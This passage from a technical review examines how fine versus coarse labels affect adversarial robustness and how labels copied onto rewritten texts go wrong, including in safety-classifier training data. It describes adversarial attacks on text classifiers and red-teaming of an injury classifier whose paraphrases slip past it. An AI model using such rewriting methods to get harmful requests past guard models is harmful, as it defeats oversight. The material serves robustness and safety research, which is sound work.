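But the earlier layers came from a network that had learned the ten classes, so they supplied ten well-separated features from the start. The experiment shows that the last layers average separate features when the labels are coarse, but not that a network trained only on coarse labels would compute such features. Li and colleagues repeated the test using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP doesn't learn from CIFAR-10's ten labels, but its training captions can contain words such as "cat" and "truck", so it has also had detailed supervision. Measuring the neurons of the networks trained from scratch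 would be a better test, since those are the networks whose robustness Li and colleagues compared.

### How the merging rule affects the result

Both studies merge the fine classes by adding logits, whereas the theory adds probabilities. The two rules can predict different groups. Suppose one logit in the first group is 6 and the other four are 0, while all five in the second group are 2. The first group has 92% of the probability, but the second has the higher sum of logits, 10 against 6. Adding logits gives weight to classes with very low predicted probability.

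In the idealised model with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, this rule wastes much of the robustness that fine labels provide. Take a network with a separate feature for each cluster and a noise-free cat. In suitable units, the cat logit is 1 and the other nine are 0. An attacker can lower the cat logit by 1/6 and raise each of the five vehicle logits by 1/6, so that both groups have a sum of 5/6. The perturbation consists of six vectors at right angles, and its length is

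√6 · (1/6) · √3072 = 22.6

The averaging network fails at 17.5. The nearest-centre rule, which the network approximates when it adds probabilities, fails at 39.2, so adding logits loses about three quarters of the theoretical gain.

The groups must also be the same size. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but with six animals and four vehicles it raises the animal sum by 6 and the vehicle sum by only 4, which can change the coarse answer. Both studies used groups of equal size and so avoided this problem.

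Adding logits can make the fine network less robust, but it can also make the network look more robust than it is. A sum of five logits can be much larger than a single logit, and large logits can make the gradient that PGD follows vanish.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read ballots, gives an example of an attack that overstates robustness. A cross-entropy attack reduced one network's accuracy to zero at a radius of 64/255, but only to 45.3% at 255/255, where the attacker may change every pixel to any value. The larger radius allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the 45.3% can't reflect real robustness. Accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew under an attack whose loss compares logits and ignores their overall scale.

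Neither label comparison used AutoAttack, which includes a loss of this kind and can give much lower robust accuracy than PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with robust accuracy at 8/255 of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. PGD may overestimate robustness more for the fine network, which has an extra layer and differently scaled outputs, and unequal errors would bias the comparison.

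### Fine labels in adversarial training

The comparisons on CIFAR and MNIST used ordinary training. A direct test would train the same network adversarially twice, once with fine labels and once with coarse labels, and attack the merged outputs. A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, although one may exist.

Two experiments on artificial data compare fine labels with adversarial training but don't combine them. Sanyal and colleagues used the discs in a plane from their Theorem 2 and gave each disc its own class. Ordinary training on these fine labels kept the decision boundary further from the discs than ordinary training on two labels did, and adversarial training on two labels kept it further away still. In a simulation with ten clusters, Li and colleagues found that ordinary training on ten labels produced a slightly more robust network than adversarial training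 did. They tried attack radii of 20 and 40 in adversarial training, and the comparison uses the better result, at 40, which is close to the greatest distance any classifier could withstand. So even in simple settings it isn't clear which of the two helps more, and it isn't known whether their gains add up.

The most closely related recent work is *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026). It fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial examples from ImageNet, using both the original classes and superclasses at up to five levels of a hierarchy. The attack takes three PGD steps and perturbs both text and images. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier adversarial fine-tuning methods on clean and perturbed images, across ImageNet and 14 other datasets. But the method adds coarse labels to fine ones, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding fine labels to coarse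 ones.

*Nested Learning For Multi-Granular Tasks* (2020) also found a benefit from using several levels of labels. Adding images with only coarse labels made the fine predictions more robust, including under attack. If fine and coarse labels each help, training on both may be better than replacing one with the other.

Results from ordinary training may not carry over to adversarial training, partly because of network size. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compared fine and coarse labels on a task with two coarse classes of four fine classes each. Fine labels gave better clean accuracy with small training sets or large networks, and coarse labels did better with large training sets or small networks. As the training set grew and fine labels lost their advantage, the network trained on them began to put more of its training images in the wrong coarse class, which suggests that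 it lacked the capacity to learn all the distinctions. Adversarial training already requires a larger network (Li and colleagues made theirs ten times as wide for the adversarial simulation), so a network large enough for fine labels in ordinary training might be too small for them in adversarial training.

Fine labels also change the attack that the network trains against. With a coarse label, the attack on a photograph of a spaniel has to change the network's output from "dog" to another class. With a fine label, changing it to the most similar breed is enough. The network then learns mainly to resist changes between breeds and may see few perturbations that push a dog towards a cat. Attacking the merged breed outputs while still training on the fine label could remedy this. It would also avoid some perturbations that change the breed in the image and make the fine label wrong.

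### Labels for parts

Part annotations, another kind of detailed label, mark which pixels of an image belong to the beak, wing or wheel. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues built classifiers that first divide an object into parts and then use a very small second network to name it. Xiao Li and colleagues scaled up the approach in 2024 with the PartImageNet++ dataset. In the feature-averaging paper, a different Li and colleagues report that both studies found substantial robustness gains from part annotations. Li and colleagues see these gains as support for their feature-averaging theory.

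If a network relies separately on a bird's beak, wings and feet, an attacker who wants it to classify the bird as an aeroplane may have to disturb all three. This resembles the argument for separate features, but a part label isn't a finer class, because all the birds in a dataset can have their beaks marked and still share the label "bird". The success of part-based models supports the general idea that richer supervision helps, but it doesn't test whether coarse classes make networks average.

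Li and colleagues write that such annotations help without additional images or larger models, but *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) objects that the two-stage models add many parameters when they classify an image, so their extra robustness might come partly from their size. It also notes that the early models were tested only on small datasets suited to parts. One of them, ROCK, has a step that blocks gradients, so gradient-based attacks may have made it look more robust than it is.

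### Labels in pretraining

Many networks are pretrained on a large general dataset and then trained further on a smaller one for a specific task. The pretraining labels can be finer than the task requires. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses this with a model in which each image consists of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole coarse class, others contain a feature of the subclass, and the rest contain only noise. A network can learn to recognise a coarse class from the common feature alone, so coarse labels do little to make it learn the subclass features. An image without the common feature would then be hard to classify.

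This model is more realistic than one in which a coarse class is a list of unrelated clusters, because its subclasses have something in common. However, it describes accuracy on new images and does not include an attacker.

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) tested coarser labels by merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into as few as 5 for pretraining. It measured robustness as how much better a network does on data from a different source than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. Robustness was highest with all 1,000 classes, slightly lower with 232, and noticeably lower still with 17, but even 5 classes were much better than no pretraining. If robustness to attacks behaved the same way, moderately fine labels would provide most of the benefit, and distinguishing every breed would add little. That is only a guess, since a change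 of camera and a deliberate perturbation are very different tests.

### What finer classes cost

Finer classes are closer together, so a perturbation of the same size is more likely to move an image from one class to another. ImageNet has separate classes for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which differ most visibly in their ears: the Norfolk's fold over, while the Norwich's stand up. Suppose people shown a photograph of a Norfolk terrier answer "Norfolk" 80% of the time, "Norwich" 15% and another breed 5%. An attack then blurs the fold of the ears, and "Norfolk" falls to 30% while "Norwich" rises to 65%, with another breed still at 5%.

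The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 0.50 over the breeds, and most people no longer see a Norfolk terrier. The distance is zero over the coarse classes because everyone still sees a dog. Adversarial training with fine labels would teach the network to call this image a Norfolk terrier, whereas the inherited coarse label "dog" would still be right. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens with real breeds, but the same radius should cause more semantic shifts among 130 kinds of dog than between dogs and trucks.

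Attacks tend to change a network's prediction to a similar class. Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, attacked four photographs of a black-footed albatross, and one network classified all four as another species of albatross. On clean images of both species, the network attended most to the beak, which looks similar in both, so a very small change was enough to alter its prediction. The misclassification alone isn't a semantic shift, because a bird expert might still name the original species.

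*Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) isolates the effect of class similarity better than most studies. It compares networks of the same type trained on different sets of 50 bird species from one collection, with some sets chosen to contain more similar species than others. Attacks succeeded more easily where neighbouring classes were closer together.

*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger difference. At an l-infinity radius of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy fell from 81% to 31% on 200 bird species, but only from 93.5% to 70.5% on 50 kinds of animal. This difference is harder to interpret because the two datasets differ in much more than granularity. For example, the bird dataset has about 27 training images per class, and the animal dataset has about 440.

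Finer labels leave fewer images per class, which is a disadvantage in itself. In CIFAR-100, a fine class has one-fifth as many images as a superclass. The early layers can still learn from every image, but the network has fewer examples of each distinction it must make and may rely on accidental details such as the background. In Nakka and Salzmann's experiment, a second network misclassified some of the albatrosses because it matched regions of water that also appear in photographs of other species.

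Annotators also make more mistakes with fine classes. About 40% of the human labels that Paleka and Sanyal used for CIFAR-100 were wrong, against about 9% for CIFAR-10. Part of the gap arises because each CIFAR-10 label was a majority vote of three people, while only one person labelled each CIFAR-100 image. Some errors disappear when classes are merged, since a Norfolk terrier mislabelled "Norwich terrier" is still correctly labelled "dog". But a network trained on the fine labels still has to fit the wrong breed, perhaps by memorising the photograph, and the extra errors could cancel the benefit of finer labels.

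### Errors that cross coarse classes

The usual measure of robust accuracy treats classifying a Norfolk terrier as a Norwich terrier as no better or worse than classifying it as a truck. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that mistakes across coarse classes have much more severe consequences. It defines a hierarchical adversarial example as one for which the network predicts a fine label from the wrong coarse class. These are a subset of ordinary adversarial examples that excludes those where only the predicted breed changes.

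An attack designed for ordinary errors gives a poor measure of hierarchical robustness, because it may stop at the nearest breed even when a perturbation towards "truck" also exists within the radius. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, therefore require the attack to leave the group. They divide ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, including one with 130 labels for dogs and one with 68 for vehicles. An attack on a dog can no longer succeed by choosing one of the other 129 dog labels. (Their perturbations imitate photographic filters and have no fixed radius, so their results can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255.)

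*Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) attacks coarse and fine labels separately. Its classifier first chooses one of eight groups, such as "bird" or "vehicle", and then passes the image to a network specialised in that group. The groups cover 393 ImageNet labels in total. Before any attack, the first stage was 96% accurate, and the specialised networks were between 78% and 90% accurate. The coarse attack tries to change the group, while the fine attack tries to change the label but keep the group correct.

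A two-stage model isn't automatically more robust, because an attacker who will accept any error needs to break only the weaker stage. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* attacked each stage of its own two-stage models separately, and these simple attacks reduced the models' robustness below that of an ordinary network with all the classes.

A hierarchy of names may also be a poor guide to how severe an error is. Confusing an edible mushroom with a poisonous one is a mistake within a coarse class, but it could be far more dangerous than confusing a mushroom with a plate. In practical applications, someone has to decide which errors are severe before choosing the groups.

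### Obtaining finer labels

Some datasets already have finer labels that can replace superclasses in training without further annotation. CIFAR-100 includes both fine classes and superclasses, and WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, provides a hierarchy for ImageNet. But words that are close in meaning may name things that look different, and feature averaging depends on what the network has to group together visually.

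If only coarse labels exist, clustering can divide each class into groups of similar images. The representations used for clustering should come from a model with broader training, because a network trained on coarse labels may have discarded the differences that the clustering is supposed to find. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's representations of CIFAR-10 images roughly form the clusters their theory assumes, with images of the same class much more alike than images of different classes. Even so, clusters within "dog" might group images by background, such as lawns or sofas, instead of by breed.

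*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) deals with a similar lack of subclass labels. Its method is meant to achieve high accuracy on the worst subclass without knowing which images belong to it. The paper calls this accuracy "robust accuracy", but it doesn't test attacks, so its results don't show that estimated subclasses help against perturbations.

A vision-language model such as CLIP can also propose subclass names. Given a photograph labelled "dog" and a list of breeds, it can choose the breed whose description fits best. Restricting the list to dogs prevents it from contradicting the coarse label. It will still confuse similar breeds, probably systematically, so people should check a sample of the labels before training on them. Part annotations require the most work, because someone has to mark regions in each image, but they can be useful where a class has no natural subclasses.

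### Testing whether they helped

A convincing test would train four networks with the same design on the same images, one for each combination of fine or coarse labels and ordinary or adversarial training. Each network would have one output per fine class and add the probabilities within each coarse class. The coarse networks would compute their training loss from these sums, and the fine networks from the separate probabilities. The two networks trained by each method would then differ only in their labels. This would remove the doubts about the extra layer, although the logits could still differ in scale.

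The attack should target the merged probabilities and include methods that don't depend on their scale or on gradients. Accuracy should fall steadily as the attack radius grows. The comparison of the adversarially trained pair should include both the best and the last checkpoints, since finer labels might affect robust overfitting as well as peak robustness. Several runs of each network would show whether a difference of a point or two is larger than expected by chance.

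Averages can also hide a loss in some classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) calls a class vulnerable if its robust accuracy is below the overall figure. Reporting robust accuracy for every fine class would show whether the new labels protect dog breeds in general or only those with many photographs. Finally, people could name the breed in a sample of perturbed training images. If fine labels help in ordinary training but not in adversarial training, and people often see a different breed after the attack, semantic shifts would be a likely reason. If people still see the original breed, the network may be too small, or the attack may stay within the coarse class.

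## Labels of rewritten text in language-model training

When developers rewrite sentences to make training data harder or more varied, they usually give each new sentence the original's label, as they do with perturbed photographs. But text has no equivalent of a small perturbation radius, because a word can only be replaced with another word, not adjusted slightly like a pixel's brightness. The number of changed words is also a poor guide to whether the label still fits. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" reverses the verdict, while "I would gladly see it again" and "a film worth watching twice" express the same opinion with no words in common.

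Language models represent words as vectors, so a norm can measure the size of a change. But a slightly shifted vector usually corresponds to no word, so nobody can read the result and label it. Attacks that produce readable text instead use similarity scores, such as the cosine between the old and new words' vectors. These scores can fail because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so tend to have similar vectors.

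*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses film reviews to show that an inherited label can stay right or become wrong after an attack. One review begins "Skip the film". When an attack changed "film" to "films", a classifier built on the language model BERT switched its answer from negative to positive. Readers still see a negative review, so the inherited label is right. In another review, an attack turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and most readers would probably also call the new text negative. Adversarial training with inherited labels would teach the classifier to call this text positive.

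A rewrite can preserve a passage's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would do this. For other tasks, a rewrite can lose much of the original meaning without affecting the label.

### How people label texts with substituted words

An early paper, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), reported that people still classified its altered texts correctly. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) designed a method to preserve meaning. But in a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, participants judged the altered text similar to the original in only 60.4% of answers. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most of the attacks it compared produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve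 the original label.

Morris and colleagues retested the 2018 attack and a later one, TextFooler. Both replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. Judges rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The 2018 attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose as a minimum. They then made TextFooler stricter by adding a grammar checker and requiring much higher word and sentence similarity. On three sets of reviews, average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, while the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Much of BERT's apparent weakness therefore depended on changes that readers would not accept, although the strict thresholds probably also block some harmless substitutions.

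Adding TextFooler's 7,382 altered reviews to BERT's training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews, whereas adding the 825 from the stricter version slightly raised it. Reviews that kept their original labels after the changes made those labels wrong could explain the difference, but TextFooler's set was also nine times as large and contained more grammatical errors. Neither set made BERT noticeably more robust.

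Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark from attacks on five language tasks, including sentiment classification. Five crowd workers labelled each candidate example, which was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label. About 90% of the generated examples were discarded. The paper's abstract attributes this to changed meanings and misled annotators, but its detailed breakdown shows a smaller role for human review. Automatic filters first removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool two further models or changing too many words. Of the rest, 30–40% were rejected because the workers didn't agree enough and 20–30% because they chose a new label. If both shares refer to all the examples that people saw, human review rejected 50–70% of them.

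Even that range may not describe the attacks' raw output, because the automatic filter removes examples that exploit one model's peculiarities. It keeps reviews whose meaning has really reversed, since those should "fool" every good model.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For sentiment, kappa averaged 0.26 before filtering and 0.52 afterwards. Some of this increase occurs simply because the filter selects for consensus. When five people split three to two over a review, no single label describes it well. The benchmark leaves such reviews out, but a training set could keep them with soft labels.

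The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 people and used nine attacks on short reviews of films and services. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, one at a time and without seeing the other version. Later in the questionnaire, participants compared altered reviews with their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4.

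| Attack | People chose the dataset's label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered reviews in a different class. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

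BAE and CLARE use a language model to choose replacement words that fit the sentence. "Great" and "dreadful" fit equally well before "film", so a fluent replacement can easily reverse the label. TextFooler tends to use near-synonyms. People gave its altered reviews the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews, although the altered reviews were rated only 2.47 for preserved meaning. FGA, a faster version of the 2018 attack, had a similar result. The original claim about the 2018 attack and the criticism by Morris and colleagues may both be right, because a review can lose part of its meaning while its sentiment remains recognisable.

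The figures near 50% are harder to interpret because participants had to choose between positive and negative. They may have read a reversed opinion in about half of the reviews, or guessed because many reviews no longer expressed a clear opinion.

Dyrmishi and colleagues varied the share of changed words up to 40% and found no correlation between that share and how often people chose the original label. A limit on changed words is the closest equivalent to a perturbation radius in these attacks, but lowering it may not make labels inherited from the original text more reliable.

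### More recent checks

Later results vary with the attack and the task. In *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd workers correctly judged the sentiment of 93% of the original film reviews in one dataset and 87% of the altered ones. That six-point drop is much smaller than the average drop in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. However, *TF-Attack* discarded ratings that differed widely, which could hide ambiguous texts.

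*LBA* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o as the judge, and it classified 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. Across five attacks, it scored only 61–66% on a measure that seems to be the share of altered reviews still given the right label. GPT-4o may share some weaknesses with the attacked model, so its errors don't prove that the attacks changed the reviews' meaning.

Rewriting can damage fact-checking data more than it damages reviews. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that only 11% of the altered texts preserved their meaning when scored by hand. About half of the examples the researchers inspected contained new false information, such as an athlete changed into a maid. About a quarter were negations, including one saying that the film *Grease* had a soundtrack when the original said it did not. Negating a true or false claim reverses its label. Automatic similarity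 scores were much higher than the manual scores because a single sentence can reverse the meaning of a long text while most of the text stays the same.

Current language models can rewrite whole passages more smoothly. Three annotators checked 300 such rewrites for *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated text, and found at least 92% of them fluent and faithful to the topic (inter-annotator kappa 0.71). But a rewrite can stay on topic and still need a new label, as when a request for help with poisoning someone becomes a question about how doctors treat poisoning.

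### Copied labels in safety-classifier data

This distinction matters for safety classifiers, also called guard models, which judge whether a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's answer is harmful. Developers can add paraphrases, translations and disguised versions of labelled requests to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise harmful content in unfamiliar wording. The label copied from the original request is correct if the new version still asks for the same thing.

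Rewriting a text can make its original label wrong. Suppose annotators have labelled "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" as harmful. A paraphrase that drops "neighbour's" could come from anyone who is locked out. Conversely, "How do I kill a child process?" is a routine programming question, but it becomes alarming if a paraphrase drops "process".

Even a faithful translation can need a different label from the original. "How do I shoot my boss at the party?" could refer to a camera or a gun, and many languages have separate verbs for the two, so the translator has to choose one meaning. If annotators labelled the ambiguous English question "harmful" to be safe, that label is wrong for a translation that is clearly about photography.

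When a rewrite puts a request inside a story, the result may still be a request for usable instructions, or only for a scene in which a character mentions them. If readers can't tell which, the text has no single correct label. Disguising a request can also garble it so badly that nobody could recover it, and the text is then labeled "harmful" even though it no longer contains a request.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to judge all paraphrases of a response alike. A language model writes the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. The training needs no new human labels because it rewards agreement between the guard model's own predictions. It assumes that a paraphrase deserves the same judgement as the original, much as TRADES assumes that a slightly perturbed image keeps its label. If a paraphrase of dangerous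 instructions leaves out a crucial step, the two texts may deserve different judgements, and training for agreement teaches the model to ignore the difference. If the model misjudged the original response, training for agreement does not correct the error.

The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025) calls unwanted changes of meaning "semantic drift". It recommends filtering rewrites with natural language inference models, which judge whether one text follows from another. The filter should check whether the rewrite follows from the original and whether the original follows from the rewrite. If a rewrite reduces detailed instructions to a summary, only the second check would reveal the loss. The filter can also make mistakes, since language models did badly on inference, among other tasks, in *Adversarial GLUE*.

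### Why the search for failures collects wrong labels

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had people label the rewrites, so their data suggest what copying the original labels would have done. They trained a classifier to detect whether a character is injured in the next sentence of a story. Contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but the classifier did not flag, and GPT-3 paraphrased them, with instructions to preserve any implied injury. Labellers found an injury in 46% of the contractors' passages but in only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases used for training.

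If every passage had contributed equally to the paraphrases, copied labels would have marked 46% of the paraphrases as injurious. The total variation distance between the copied labels and the labellers' answers is 0.25, so by Dong and colleagues' Lemma 4.2 at least a quarter of the copied labels would have been wrong. If the researchers had used the label that the contractors intended, 79% of the labels would have been wrong.

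Ziegler and colleagues kept only the GPT-3 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless, and a paraphrase that has lost its injury is more likely to pass. Many of the kept paraphrases can therefore have a wrong inherited label even if GPT-3 rarely removes injuries. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 paraphrases of injurious passages have lost the injury, and that the classifier accepts 90% of these 50 and mistakenly accepts 2% of the other 950. It then accepts 45 harmless texts and 19 injurious ones, so about 70% of the apparent adversarial examples have a wrong inherited label, compared with 5% of all the paraphrases. If the classifier improves and accepts only 0.5% of the injurious texts, the share rises to about 90%.

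A search that keeps rewritten texts when a classifier contradicts their inherited labels can collect texts that the rewriting has made harmless. Training on the inherited labels would then teach the classifier to flag harmless text. Ziegler and colleagues used human labels, and their adversarial training doubled the time that contractors with a rewriting tool needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes. The classifier rejected about the same share of harmless ordinary passages after adversarial training (24.5%) as before (25.5%). They did not train a version on copied labels, so their results don't show how much the improvement depended on relabelling.

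### Borderline cases

Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to count a sentence as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to begin before the sentence ended and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries.

Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and training treated "unsure" as injurious. If labellers disagreed about a passage, training used the research team's label if there was one, otherwise the most common answer, and in a tie the answer closer to "injurious". But 89% of the training passages had only one label, so most disagreements went undetected.

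Two people labelled each test passage. They disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Only 2.4% of the ordinary passages contained an injury, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree about 95% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.92 for the ordinary passages. For the adversarial passages, kappa would be about 0.62 if 84% contained an injury, as in the final test set of rewrites.

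The failures became less clear-cut as the classifier improved. One researcher rated ten failures from each version. The worst from the original classifier was a passage about a character who has lost a hand, while the worst from the final version was a scene in which a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which only implies that he has died. Contractors tended to write borderline examples, particularly against the more robust classifiers, although the researchers still found blatant ones with the same tool.

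Counting "unsure" as injurious makes a classifier cautious but discards information about the uncertainty. If four out of ten people see an injury in a passage, a soft label of 0.4 would record this. Developers could still be cautious by flagging texts at a low predicted probability. Ziegler and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.2%, so a classifier that had learned the soft label would still have flagged the passage. Soft labels require several annotators per text, or annotators who can state how confident they are.

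### One harmful label or many hazard categories

Developers can use a single label, "harmful", or a taxonomy of hazards such as fraud, self-harm, harassment and violations of privacy. The single label is more likely to remain correct after a rewrite, just as "dog" is more likely than the name of a breed to remain correct after a perturbation. For example, a paraphrase of a request to publish a former partner's address might put more emphasis on frightening the partner. Annotators may then change the label from "privacy" to "harassment", but they will still call the request harmful.

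Two annotators who choose the same hazard category also agree that the text is harmful, so merging the categories into a single "harmful" label never lowers raw agreement. A taxonomy could still be worthwhile because "harmful" on its own leaves annotators to decide what counts, whereas a hazard category can be defined as specifically as injuries were. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries partly because people without special training can recognise them. Their labellers' high agreement may not extend to a general "harmful" label, or to categories that require legal or technical knowledge.

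Agreement beyond chance can be higher on a task with more classes. Before human filtering in *Adversarial GLUE*, kappa, which measures this agreement, averaged 0.33 on an inference task with three classes and 0.11 on one with two. The two tasks also differed in their texts and questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

Ziegler and colleagues used only one hazard, and *Guarding the Meaning* uses a single safety probability, so neither tests whether finer categories improve robustness. The image experiments are weak grounds for predicting whether they would. The feature-averaging theory describes networks that start from tiny random weights. It suggests that "harmful" is a bad label because it groups fraud with self-harm, which have little in common. Ziegler and colleagues instead started from a pretrained language model, which has probably already learned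 to distinguish such subjects and may keep them separate even with a single label.

If a taxonomy divides only the harmful texts, it might have a category for poisoning but leave chemistry homework and detective fiction in one large harmless class. A classifier could then learn to recognise the topic of poison instead of an intention to harm. Harmless categories that cover the same topics as the harmful ones would help it learn the difference.

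Hazard categories also overlap, unlike the classes in CIFAR-10. A request can involve both fraud and a violation of privacy, so the classifier needs a separate yes-or-no output for each category. Adding these outputs into one harm score would be a mistake, since 0.6 for fraud and 0.7 for privacy add up to more than 1. If the outputs are accurate probabilities, the probability of any harm is at least the highest one, 0.7. A fair comparison with a single-label classifier would attack a merged score, such as the maximum, and people would have to label the rewrites under both schemes.

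## How to audit and correct labels

An audit should start with the source labels, because every perturbed copy inherits them. The auditors write down what each class covers and flag images whose labels look suspicious. Several people relabel those images without seeing the old labels, and the auditors settle any disagreements. For each image, the auditors then correct the label, soften it or remove the image. They retrain the network and compare it with the old one on a corrected test set, using both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Perturbed images need a separate check afterwards.

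### Defining the classes

Annotators can't label consistently until someone decides where each class ends. According to Krizhevsky's description of CIFAR-10, "automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. Annotators who don't know this have to guess how to label a pickup, and they may disagree even though they see the same vehicle. A useful class definition names the class that people most easily confuse with it and shows pictures of borderline cases. It should also cover toys, drawings, reflections, partly hidden objects and images with more than one object.

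Even careful definitions change once labelling begins. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes relabelling all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked on groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they looked through its images and recorded a working definition of each class in a shared table. They still had to settle questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and the team added special marks for imitations and reflections. At first the annotators tried to label every visible object, including cars a few dozen pixels wide in a picture of a balloon. The labels depended on how hard each person looked, so the team restricted the task to objects that stand out at first sight. The annotators are now going through the images a second time with the final rules.

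A pilot on a few hundred images would reveal many gaps in the label definitions before they affect the whole dataset. If a definition changes later, someone has to recheck the images labelled under the old one.

### Flagging suspects with confident learning

The best-known method for finding suspicious labels is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang assembled from earlier ideas (*Confident Learning*, 2019). It needs only the assigned labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities. The classifier must not have been trained on the image it is predicting, since it might have memorised a wrong label. The usual solution is to split the data into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every image has a prediction.

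For each class j, the algorithm then computes a threshold:

t_j = average predicted probability of class j over all images labelled j

An image labelled i counts as a probable member of class j if its predicted probability of j is at least the threshold t_j. If the image meets the thresholds for several classes, it counts only toward the most probable one. If it meets none, it is left out of the count.

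Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", and the network gives a photograph labelled "cat" a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". The network predicts "dog", but with less confidence than it usually has about dogs, so the algorithm doesn't flag the image. It would flag the image if the probability for "dog" were 0.95. Without separate thresholds, a class about which the network is always overconfident would produce many false alarms.

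The counts form a table with one row for each assigned label and one column for each probable true class. Suppose 5,000 images are labelled "cat", and the algorithm counts 3,800 as cats and 200 as dogs, leaving out 1,000. Scaling the counts up to 5,000 gives an estimate of 250 dogs mislabelled as cats. The auditors can review the 200 images counted as dogs. Or they can rank the 5,000 images by margin, which is the predicted probability of the assigned label minus that of the most probable other class, and review the 250 with the lowest margins.

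Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The main conditions are that mislabelling depends only on the true class, and that every predicted probability is on the same side of its threshold as an ideal prediction. Real data violate the first condition, because people are more likely to mislabel a strange-looking cat than an ordinary one.

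In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten standard datasets. Five crowd workers reviewed each image or text selected for checking, and its label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them saw the assigned class in it. The table shows five of the datasets. Its last column counts the cases where a majority agreed on the class the algorithm suggested.

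| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Share of dataset | Majority for the suggested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (test set) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (test set) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (test set) | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |
| IMDB film reviews (test set) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% | 173 |

Across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but only 20% on CIFAR-10. Many false alarms were correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine or a runway seen from inside a cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flags on CIFAR-10 match poorly with those people recognise.

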